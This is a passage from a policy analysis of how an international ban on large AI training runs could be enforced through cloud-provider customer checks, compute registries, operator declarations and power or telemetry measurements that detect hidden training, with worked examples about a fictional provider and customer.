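Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. This is the closest thing in current American law to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for AI computing. If a data center begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license at that point, even if the data center bought its chips years earlier. Data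 centers that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most places to pass chips on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, these reports are due monthly. BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from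 them.

### The effect abroad and the objections

The rule has disrupted business in Southeast Asia well before its 90-day deadline, evidently because companies were unwilling to count on getting a license. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

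*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that data centers in Singapore will have to trace their clients' direct and indirect owners to make sure that no client is a shell company for a Chinese parent. Garekar expects a two-tier market, in which local operators need export licenses while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. The Singaporean government replied that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. It is also looking for ways to keep "trusted access" to chips for its own companies.

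Most of the industry's formal objections are still to come, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to include the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also says BIS's position on the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely is "contestable." That complaint is fair on its face, because BIS had said for years that such access was outside its rules. The industry is also likely to object that the rule has no exception for foreign-made equipment with only a small amount of American content.

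SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, applied regardless of use or cluster size. Commerce never enforced that scheme and has now formally repealed it. The new limit on remote access, by contrast, has a size threshold and an exemption for one use. The license requirement for the five countries has neither, so the association could make much of the same complaint about it.

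### What a ban would need instead

The November rule is poorly suited to a training ban because its main purpose is to limit China's access to American technology.

| | November 2026 rule | Training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Everyone, including the provider's own AI division |
| Data centers | Outside the United States | Every declared site |
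| Chips | Those under US export controls | All AI chips, whoever made them |
| Measure | Capacity available to the customer | Total FLOP used in training |
| Exempt uses | Recommender systems | None on the customer's word alone |

The second row is perhaps the strangest. Supplying chips to a data center inside the United States is not an export, so Chinese companies may still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues observe. The rule does not cover Tarnmoor's largest site, which has 120,000 H100s.

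The difference in measures is the most serious one for a ban. Capacity is like the width of a pipe, and a training run depends on how much flows through it. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, a customer using 758 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Velden wants only 512, which is 8.1 million TPP and comfortably below the limit. But in 30 days it could perform

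512 × (1.978 × 10^15) × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

It would pass the Monitored Threshold in five and a half hours and the Strict Threshold on the 23rd day. Neither Velden nor Tarnmoor would have broken the November rule. If Velden moved its headquarters to Canada and had no Chinese parent, it could rent ten times as many chips and the limit on remote access still wouldn't apply.

The rule sets one useful precedent for a ban by making data centers responsible for knowing who owns their customers and threatening them with the loss of future chips if they don't. Data centers take that threat seriously, but it would do little to deter a provider that can buy from Huawei.

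### How low to set the threshold

Egan and Heim proposed starting with customers that use about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They put the cost of such a run at $50 million and expected only a handful of customers to be affected, all of whom could absorb the paperwork. A ban has to catch much smaller runs. Converting FLOP into H100-hours (one H100 running for one hour) shows how much smaller:

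| Size of training run | H100-hours at 50% utilization | Cost at an assumed $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,800 | $7,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 28,000 | $70,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 281,000 | $700,000 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (roughly GPT-4) | 5.6 million | $14 million |

Even these figures slightly favor the customer, because a bill shows how long someone rented the chips but not how much computation they did. To be certain that nobody had exceeded 10^22 FLOP, Tarnmoor would have to assume full utilization and start checking at about 1,400 H100-hours. A hospital that rents one eight-chip server to run a finished model would reach that threshold in about a week without training anything.

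Full checks on every such customer would be expensive. If a check takes $2,000 of staff time (another assumed figure), it adds 0.2% to Velden's bill of about $920,000 but more than a quarter to the cost of a $7,000 rental. Financial institutions already operate under a broad regime, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that they spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022. KYC also has many critics in finance.

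Small providers would suffer most, because they would need compliance staff but have fewer customers to spread the cost over. Interconnected, a bilingual technology blog, made this objection when the White House was first considering whether to make cloud providers report on their customers. It predicted that the rules would strengthen the biggest companies, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had been promoting the idea. The blog still supported know-your-customer (KYC) rules, partly because the big clouds already meet the demanding compliance standards of their banking customers. It also doubted that any computing threshold could work, and argued that a customer's identity matters more than how much computing it uses. That makes sense for keeping terrorists and sanctioned companies away from AI, but the ban forbids any customer, even a respectable university, from training too large a model.

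Egan and Heim's scheme would also reduce privacy. Tarnmoor would hold the home addresses and identity numbers of its customers' owners, which would be a target for thieves. However, the scheme never requires a provider to look at a customer's code or data.

The draft agreement lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so fully investigating a customer who never rents more than 16 at once would achieve little. Such customers could show identification, sign a statement of use and have their hours counted. The full check on owners, resellers and approvals would begin when a customer exceeded both 16 chips at once and 1,400 H100-hours in a year. Velden would face the full check, but the hospital and a student who rents 64 chips for an afternoon would not.

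Sixteen H100s is about one forty-seventh of the November threshold, so the full check would still cover many more companies than American law does now. The light check could not be a formality, because the cloud makes small violations affordable to far more people. Renting 16 H100s for a week costs about $7,000, while buying them costs around $500,000.

### Adding up use across providers

Applying any of these thresholds requires knowing the customer's total use across all providers, but Tarnmoor knows only what Velden rents from Tarnmoor. Velden could train on Tarnmoor's chips for ten days, save the unfinished model, and continue at another provider. Moving the model is fairly easy. The saved state of a model with 100 billion parameters might be 1.4 terabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Using 512 chips at a time, Velden could stay under 10^22 FLOP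 on every account by moving about every five hours. Reaching 10^24 FLOP this way would take about a hundred accounts, which is inconvenient but possible, especially if software handles the moves.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers began to split larger sums across days and accounts. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. A ban could likewise make it a crime to divide chip rentals to avoid a check. Prosecutors would then need to prove only that a customer had done this, which should be easier than reconstructing what it trained.

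Even a customer with a valid approval could exploit the gap. Suppose Velden has approval for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, shows it to three providers, and uses the full amount at each. Every provider has checked the approval and kept Velden within its limit, but Velden has performed 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, three times the approved amount.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch customers who split their purchases, but they warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another, and they ask the government for guidance. A registry run by a public body would avoid most of this problem. Each provider would report the customer's identity, the type of chip and the hours used. The registry would add up the figures by ultimate owner and warn the providers when a customer neared a limit, without telling them which other providers the customer had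 used. For an approved run, the registry could keep a balance of FLOP, and each provider would reserve FLOP from it before starting the job. If the first of Velden's three providers reserved the full balance, the second would have none left to reserve.

The registry could also reduce the cost of the checks by verifying each customer once and issuing a certificate that every provider accepts. Small providers would then not need to trace shareholders themselves, and fewer companies would hold copies of passports. To cover customers who rent chips in more than one country, the registry would have to be international, or national registries would have to exchange totals. The Coalition Technical Body would be the natural host.

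The registry would have drawbacks. It would show how much computing nearly every AI company uses, which would be valuable information to a rival or an intelligence service. It would also produce false alarms, because a large university's many small projects might look like one big run. And it can add up rentals only when it can link them to the same customer. If Velden recruits a hundred front companies whose owners on paper have no visible tie to it, the registry will list a hundred small customers. Shared payment sources, login addresses or staff might reveal the connection, but somebody would have to look for them.

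### When the provider is its own customer

KYC depends on a provider that can question a customer and refuse to serve it. When Google trains Gemini on its own chips, the provider and the customer are the same company, so Google already knows who the customer is and who owns it. If its cloud division had its AI division fill in a form about the intended use, a regulator would learn from it only what the company chose to disclose, and the cloud division could hardly turn the AI division away. Meta's chips raise the same problem, since Meta runs no large cloud and mostly uses its chips itself.

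This is a large exception, because most of the five companies that own the bulk of the world's AI computing capacity develop AI models of their own. A provider's large investment in an outside AI company can also weaken the check, because it gives the provider a reason not to look closely. In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might also monitor and record their internal use, but left the details to further research.

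Recording internal use is the right start, but the ban would also require sending the record to someone outside the company. Each internal project above the threshold could have its own account in the registry, with a named person responsible for it and the same approval that Velden would need. A company could still file a false description of its own job, and identity checks would not expose it. Somebody would have to check what the chips were actually doing.

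## Reporting what the chips are doing

A cloud company keeps detailed records of how customers use its chips so that it can bill them, repair faults and plan capacity. These records show much more about the size of a job than about its content. Tarnmoor, the invented provider, would know to the hour how long its 512-chip customer Velden had used each machine in Frankfurt, but it might not know whether Velden was training a language model or simulating the weather.

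### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud providers know about their customers' computing, based on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers. Every provider has billing data showing which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Customers can hardly falsify these data, since the provider generates them. Providers also track power draw and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. A customer can distort those readings by running its job in an unusual way, but this makes the job slower and more expensive. Providers do not normally collect the code, the data or the model.

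How much more a provider could find out depends on what it is renting out.

| Arrangement | What the customer controls | What the provider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Its own inputs and settings | Usually the program and the model, because the provider installs them |
| Virtual machine | The operating system and everything that runs on it | Billing, power, traffic and some chip activity |
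| Whole machine ("bare metal") | All the software | Billing, power and traffic |
| Confidential computing | Code and data that the hardware hides from the operator | Billing, power, traffic and whatever the customer chooses to prove |

A virtual machine runs on top of a hypervisor, a layer of the provider's software that divides up the physical machine. The provider can take readings from that layer. It could often use the layer to look into the customer's memory too, but its contracts prevent this. According to Heim and colleagues, providers don't open customer data without permission unless this is necessary to keep the cluster working or required by law. A ban could include such a requirement.

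When a customer rents a whole machine, there is no hypervisor, so the provider cannot see inside the machine and controls only its network and power supply. Large AI jobs usually do not share machines anyway, so whole-machine rental is a natural choice for the customers most relevant to a ban.

Confidential computing goes further: the chip isolates and encrypts the customer's code and data so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. Nvidia's H100 has this feature. It works well for protecting a hospital's patient records, but under a ban, Tarnmoor would be unable to comply if a government ordered it to look at Velden's job.

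The same feature can also produce evidence of what a chip is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key installed at the factory. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. This lets the inspector confirm, without seeing Velden's data, that the approved program is running. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use, and that proofs about training were less developed than audits of finished models. Until these methods work reliably, a declared site should probably switch the feature off for large customers, or allow it only where the proof goes to the inspectors.

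Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers in AI regulation:

- A *securer* protects models and other secrets from theft. Good providers can keep out opportunists but probably not a determined state. The role matters under a ban because a thief who copies a powerful model has no need to train one.
- A *record keeper* stores information about customers and their use of the chips. Providers already do this.
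- A *verifier* checks that customers and their jobs are what they claim to be. Providers can measure the size of a job fairly well and can probably recognize large-scale training, but they can't confirm details of the code or data without seeing them.
- An *enforcer* cuts off customers who break the rules, which any provider can do to an account today.

The cloud provider's role as verifier is the one in doubt. A recent case outside AI training shows how much a provider can verify without opening a customer's files.

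### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. On August 6 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms forbid that use, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review.

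Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had never opened the customer's content. They had used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, and found that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. This supported parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions in question. It never established for itself what the stored files contained, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* also points out.

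The records of storage use presumably existed in May as well. By August the investigators also had a precise allegation to test, from people whose information Microsoft could not have obtained by keeping better records. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company's privacy commitments kept it from seeing.

Publicity also alerted the customer. The Guardian's reporting, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, suggests that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A partly trained AI model would be far quicker to move than such a large archive of phone calls.

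The final account, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the findings unchanged. The company promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing and gave employees a new channel for raising concerns, anonymously if they wish. It did not promise to start looking at what customers store. An operator under a ban would need a similar channel and would also have to examine more than business records.

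### The two reports a ban would require

The draft agreement provides for a general declaration of what a site's chips are doing and a much more detailed report on each sizable training run.

The operator of the site makes the declaration, which covers every workload, whether or not it has anything to do with training. (Strictly, Article VII only lists such declarations among the methods that the Coalition Technical Body may choose, but it is hard to imagine the monitoring without them.)

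Under Article IV, the state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to the technical body before the run starts. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff get supervised access to the code and data, and may refuse the run if that access is inadequate. Two inspectors, one representing the United States and the other China, must then approve the run in writing. Both must be physically present at the training facility, and either can refuse or demand changes.

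The inspectors also check that the code uses only whitelisted techniques. Scher and colleagues want approved runs to use methods the technical body already knows, since a novel method would be a sign that somebody had been doing prohibited research.

Monitoring continues after approval. The developer may make small changes that the technical body has cleared in advance, and must report each one. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behavior.

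Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and doesn't require them to give reasons. A Chinese inspector could delay an American company's application for months. The risk of retaliation should discourage the American and Chinese inspectors from doing this to each other's companies, but a German or Indian company would have no inspector to retaliate on its behalf. A time limit of perhaps two weeks and a duty to explain refusals would reduce the problem without weakening the veto.

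Tarnmoor can't write the detailed report, because it doesn't have Velden's code and Velden wouldn't want to hand it over. Velden should send the code and data directly to the authorities. Tarnmoor needs only the approval number, the number of chips the approval covers and the FLOP limit.

### A sample declaration

Suppose Velden rents its 512 H100s as whole machines for 30 days. It plans to offer a chatbot based on a freely downloadable model with 70 billion parameters, published before the ban, and to fine-tune that model on some of the chips. Fine-tuning 64 chips' worth for ten days at 50% utilization takes

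64 × (1.978 × 10^15) × 0.5 × 864,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is above the Monitored Threshold, so Velden needs approval, but below the limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models. The declaration might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 512 H100s in Frankfurt, with serial numbers | Tarnmoor |
| Period | 30 days | Tarnmoor |
| Arrangement | Whole machines, all software installed by Velden | Tarnmoor |
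| Most FLOP possible | 2.6 × 10^24 | Tarnmoor |
| Job A | Inference on the 70-billion-parameter model, about 1 trillion tokens, on all chips not needed for job B | Only Velden |
| Job B | Fine-tuning the same model on 64 chips for ten days, 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Only Velden |
| Starting model for job B | Fingerprint of the file; no earlier fine-tuning | Only Velden |
| Approval for job B | Number and FLOP limit | Technical body |

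(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

The fourth row comes directly from the billing records. Heim and colleagues call this kind of figure a theoretical compute budget. Velden could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days at 50% utilization, or at most 2.6 × 10^24 at 100%.

A customer with 195 H100s or fewer cannot reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, however efficiently it uses them. For the many customers this small, Tarnmoor could therefore rule out a prohibited run on its own chips that month without knowing anything about their jobs.

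It can't clear Velden this way, and Velden's own figures don't help much. Inference takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, so job A amounts to about

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two jobs together account for only about 7% of the ceiling. That isn't suspicious in itself, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But if Velden had instead trained a new model on all 512 chips for the whole month, at 50% utilization, it would have broken the ban and received the same bill from Tarnmoor.

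Other routine readings can narrow the possibilities. Large training runs tend to keep the chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between machines and little to or from the internet, whereas a chatbot exchanges data with its users all day. Researchers have trained software on such readings to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the software would be as accurate in a working data center, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves and had no reason to disguise them. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. An inspector would therefore need to compare Velden's declaration with independent measurements, and sometimes rerun part of a job.

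### Runs in installments

The declaration includes the starting model's history because the draft doesn't define when one training run ends and the next begins. Velden could split up a run without changing providers by ending each session after five hours, just short of 10^22 FLOP, and starting again the next morning. If each session counted as a separate run, Velden would never need approval, but after about 110 sessions of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, it would have used as much compute as a prohibited run.

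The limit on further training has the same weakness. A developer could give an old model a dozen rounds of fine-tuning, each just under 10^23 FLOP, and exceed 10^24 FLOP in total.

The obvious remedy is to count FLOP by model instead of by session. Every declaration would identify the model file that training starts from and state how many FLOP have been used to train it since the ban began, and the new total would be recorded with the saved file. Velden's second session would then start at 9 × 10^21 FLOP and cross the Monitored Threshold within the hour. A dishonest customer could still change the file slightly, so that its fingerprint no longer matched, and present it as a different model. Inspectors who suspected this could ask to see how the supposedly new model was made.

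Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total computing it does. A customer whose machines could cross a threshold in hours deserves attention even if each of its declared jobs is small. Heim and colleagues also argue that, with a threshold slightly above the computing used to train today's largest models, a developer would have to divide a next-generation training run among more than ten providers to stay under it, and few providers are big enough. That argument doesn't work for the draft agreement, because its thresholds are so low that a great many providers could each host a piece.

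### The number of reports

Heim and colleagues designed their scheme around an American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is ten thousand times higher than the Monitored Threshold. They calculate that a 10^26 FLOP run needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, so only a handful of companies would report one.

As a rough estimate of the paperwork, suppose developers devoted just 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 to runs of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Each run would take about 14,000 H100-hours at 50% utilization, so developers could complete around 125,000 runs a year, or 340 a day. On the same assumptions, Tarnmoor's American campus would host about two new runs a day. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on the premises, would have to check the code and sign for each run.

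The data would be harder to review than the code. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a small model of a billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 terabytes of text. No inspector could read that much, so software would have to search it and people would look at samples.

There are even more general declarations, but they are easier to handle. In a managed service, the provider's scheduling software already logs every job, so Tarnmoor could send the log automatically. It can't do this for whole-machine rentals, because it sees only that one customer is occupying 64 servers for a month, not the hundreds of jobs the customer runs on them. Rental contracts would have to require Velden to keep its own job log and pass it on.

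The draft lets the technical body reduce this burden by granting exemptions and by giving activities it considers safe a presumption of approval up to the Strict Threshold. The body could also approve a standard recipe once and let developers reuse it with similar data, so that inspectors could focus on runs that depart from it. Raising the Monitored Threshold to 10^23 FLOP would leave every run in the estimate above below the threshold. But Scher and colleagues want medium-sized runs monitored partly to detect whether algorithms are improving despite the ban, and a higher threshold would delay that detection. Standard recipes therefore seem the better option to start with.

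### Reports straight from the chips

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a way to avoid much of this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Under his plan, chips in large clusters would send data about their computation to a remote "governor" and would need its regular permission to continue. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the Strict Threshold, but the same method could enforce a lower cap.

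In one design, a protected circuit on each chip would count the chip's operations, sign the count with a secret key and send it to an agency. The agency would add up the counts from all the chips in a cluster and issue a permit for a further amount of computation. If no permit arrived, the chips would stop.

If the chips report their own activity, nobody has to trust the company's account of how much it has computed. This matters most where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, which Heim and colleagues warn gives them "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A signed count from the hardware would also replace Tarnmoor's ceiling of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP with the number of operations Velden's chips actually performed.

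A count of operations still doesn't show their purpose, because a busy chatbot and a prohibited training run can have the same total. If Velden's chips performed 10^24 operations, the agency would have to rely on Velden's statement about whether they were training a model or answering questions, or get proof of which program was running.

The larger obstacle is that existing chips were not built for this. Scher and colleagues include on-chip mechanisms among the draft's possible methods, but they expect current chips to have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. An owner could also refuse to install the necessary update. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat undetected, though weaker versions could be ready in months. Retrofitting chips that are already tracked might take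 another one or two years. A ban that began soon would therefore have to start with declarations from operators like Tarnmoor, checked by on-site inspectors.

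## Checking the reports against measurements

Tarnmoor's billing records can't show whether its customer Velden is running the chatbot and the fine-tuning job it declared. But an inspector can measure the power the chips draw and the data they send to one another. Researchers published four experiments in 2026 on how reliably such measurements distinguish training from other work.

### Why training leaves a different trace

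During inference, a model passes data through its layers, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass and an optimizer update. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. It consists mostly of moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's arithmetic circuits are mostly idle and its power draw briefly dips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update is the most recognizable sign of training on a single chip. Training also uses more memory, because the chip must hold the proposed changes as well as the model.

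Inference has two phases. Processing a user's prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, much as training does. When the model generates its answer token by token, those circuits are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

The power draw of a training run on many chips also rises and falls regularly. The chips compute at the same time, then pause together about once a second to exchange results, and their power draw falls by about 30% during the pause. A chatbot's power draw doesn't follow this regular pattern, because its users send requests at irregular times.

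Training a model and serving it to users differ most in network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model trained on groups of 128 H100s. During training, each group had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second to stay in sync with the others. The same group would need only about 85 kilobytes a second to handle text for users, about 1.5 million times less.

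### What each method needs

Before the 2026 experiments, Scher and Thiergart also estimated how feasible various methods are and how long each would take to develop.

| Method | What inspectors need | Feasibility and development time, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry from the chip's own sensors | Readings that nobody can falsify | Medium, under 1 year |
| Power or other readings compared with recordings of approved work | A sensor at the chips, and temporary access to the code | High, under 2 years |
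| Meter for the whole building | A fast meter outside the operator's control | No separate estimate |
| Limits on bandwidth between chips | Special network equipment, cameras and visits | High, under 2 years |
| Rerunning a sample of declared jobs | Code, data and a data center that both sides trust | Medium, 1–5 years |

The methods at the top reveal less about the customer's work, while rerunning a job reveals nearly all of it. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. For example, an inspector who reads all the code needs no new equipment, but the customer may find this access much harder to accept.

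### Measuring single chips

The first of the experiments, published in June, used sensors that data-center chips already have. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200, and trained software to judge from 30 seconds of readings whether a chip was running AI training. The software was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work.

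The software doesn't access the customer's code or data, but its results are reliable only if its readings are accurate. Tarnmoor can take readings directly from virtual machines. On whole machines like Velden's, the readings normally pass through an operating system that the customer controls, so the customer could falsify them. Tarnmoor's own readings are also insufficient evidence if Tarnmoor is under suspicion. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their result conditional on tamper-resistant hardware.

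A separate sensor avoids this problem. In the September study, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of an H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it. The probe took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still around 95% at 1/256 of that rate, so cheaper equipment might be good enough.

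For inference, however, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only prompt reading. A working chatbot also generates answers, so the 97% figure may not apply to it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tested both versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on new recordings from an H200. One version misclassified 2.4% of honest prompt reading as training. The other misclassified all of it, so an inspector using that version would have accused every customer with long prompts.

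Kimpson's own method, published in November, checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. It also used a probe on a real H200. Software learned from recordings of the declared work (generating text, reading prompts and standing idle), without any examples of training, and then flagged anything different. On the test day it found all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

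That false-alarm figure is less impressive than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The 28 minutes of inference produced no false alarms, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of six an hour. Kimpson also used a single small model, with 168 million parameters compared with 70 billion for Velden's.

The method also depends on good recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip stood idle, which any inspector would notice. A worse and less obvious mistake made the monitor miss all 188 training episodes without raising a single false alarm. Kimpson had fitted the software only to text generation but also used idle time when setting the alarm level. Idle time differed so much from text generation that the level ended up too high for training to reach. To catch such failures, inspectors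 should occasionally run a known training job and check that the alarm sounds.

### Measuring a whole building

Metering a whole building's power takes far fewer meters than metering each chip. In an October 2026 simulation, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the once-a-second rise and fall that a large training run causes in an entire facility's power draw. Their software uses a technique from sonar to follow this pattern as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute recordings that contained no large run.

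The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blurs the beat and cuts detection to about a third. A billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would be useless for this.

Kimpson and colleagues based the training side of the simulation on published power measurements. For inference, they had to build their own model of a chatbot service, and they haven't compared it with a real service. False alarms come from inference, so the 1% false alarm rate is the less certain of the two figures.

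Across the four experiments, detection rates for disguised training ranged from less than half to nearly 100%. The disguise often made the training slower or less efficient.

### What carries over to a cloud site

None of the experiments on real hardware measured more than eight chips working together. Tarnmoor has 6,000 chips in Frankfurt, used by many customers, and the building-wide method is the hardest to apply there. In the simulation, one job normally used 90% of the power going to AI work. The method still worked when Kimpson and colleagues reduced that share to 20%, but Velden has less than 9% of Tarnmoor's Frankfurt chips. Even a clear beat would not show which customer caused it.

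Two permitted activities can produce a similar beat: training that the ban allows, and a finished model processing a large batch of stored documents. Even a detector that identifies the beat perfectly would flag both, so inspectors need to compare its alarms with the list of approved runs and the number of chip-hours each customer has used.

Meters on individual racks would help a great deal, as long as Tarnmoor gives each large customer its own racks. That should be easy to do for Velden, which rents 64 whole servers. For customers who rent one or two chips in a shared server, Tarnmoor would have to put probes on individual chips or rely on telemetry.

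Having several chip types in one building is a smaller problem, at least if they all come from Nvidia. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their software on eight types and tested it on the ninth, it classified more than 99% of ordinary work correctly. Software trained on a single laptop or desktop chip did much worse, often getting less than half right on data-center chips. None of the experiments used Google, Amazon or Huawei chips. This is a serious gap because Google's chips make up a large share of the world's stock.

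Kimpson's check of declared work would suit a managed service that runs the same few models for months, but it would work poorly for a research customer because every new kind of job needs its own recording. Inspectors would also have to record each job over several sessions, even if the work doesn't change. In a small side test, software trained on a few minutes of text generation from one day flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. Kimpson hasn't tested the method with dozens of declared jobs.

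Some training also looks like inference for long stretches. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and the training process scores them and then updates the model's parameters. The draft agreement counts all of this as training, but a probe would record mostly text generation. Gargiulo and Kulp's training examples were all ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how well a probe would recognize reinforcement learning.

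### Honest customers flagged for each violation

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose Tarnmoor has 1,000 honest customers who aren't training anything and one who is carrying out a prohibited run. Tarnmoor takes one 30-second reading from each and uses Rahman and Tajdari's software, with its false-alarm rate of 3.06%. The expected number of honest customers flagged is

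1,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 31.

The software would also have a 98.9% chance of flagging the violator. An inspector who picked one of the flagged customers at random would have about a 3% chance of picking the violator.

More readings can make this better or worse, depending on the rule for opening an investigation. A day contains 2,880 readings of 30 seconds, so an honest customer would trigger about 88 false alarms daily. If a single alarm were enough, Tarnmoor would be investigating everyone. A better rule is to take ten readings and investigate only if at least five are positive.

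| Rule | Honest customers flagged, out of 1,000 | Chance of catching the violator |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 31 | 98.9% |
| Five of ten readings, errors independent | 0.006 | Nearly 100% |
| Five of ten readings, same error every time | 31 | 98.9% |

The middle row is too optimistic because errors on the same job are not independent. A legitimate job that looks like training at noon will probably still look like it at one o'clock, and if the software makes the same mistake every time, repeating the check doesn't help. The true figure is presumably between the last two rows, and only tests on real customers' jobs could show where.

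In their building study, Kimpson and colleagues combined the readings more carefully, using a test that keeps a running score and raises an alarm only when the accumulated evidence is strong. They set the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 0.1%, however long the test continues, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. If the test worked as well for individual customers, Tarnmoor, which has one violator, could expect about one honest customer to be flagged. But the guarantee again assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold for real customers.

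The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to check fewer customers. Billing records alone can rule out a prohibited run in a given month on a customer's H100s if the customer has 195 or fewer. Assuming only 50 of the 1,000 honest customers have more than that, one reading would wrongly flag one or two of them instead of 31. Inspectors could also record each job they investigate and find honest, so that it doesn't trigger another investigation the following week.

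Tarnmoor and the inspectors would still disagree about how sensitive the alarm should be. A provider wants few false alarms because each one annoys a paying customer, while an inspector would rather have too many than miss a prohibited run. Rahman and Tajdari's software can be made more or less sensitive without retraining, so the agreement would need to specify who chooses the setting.

### Limiting the links between chips

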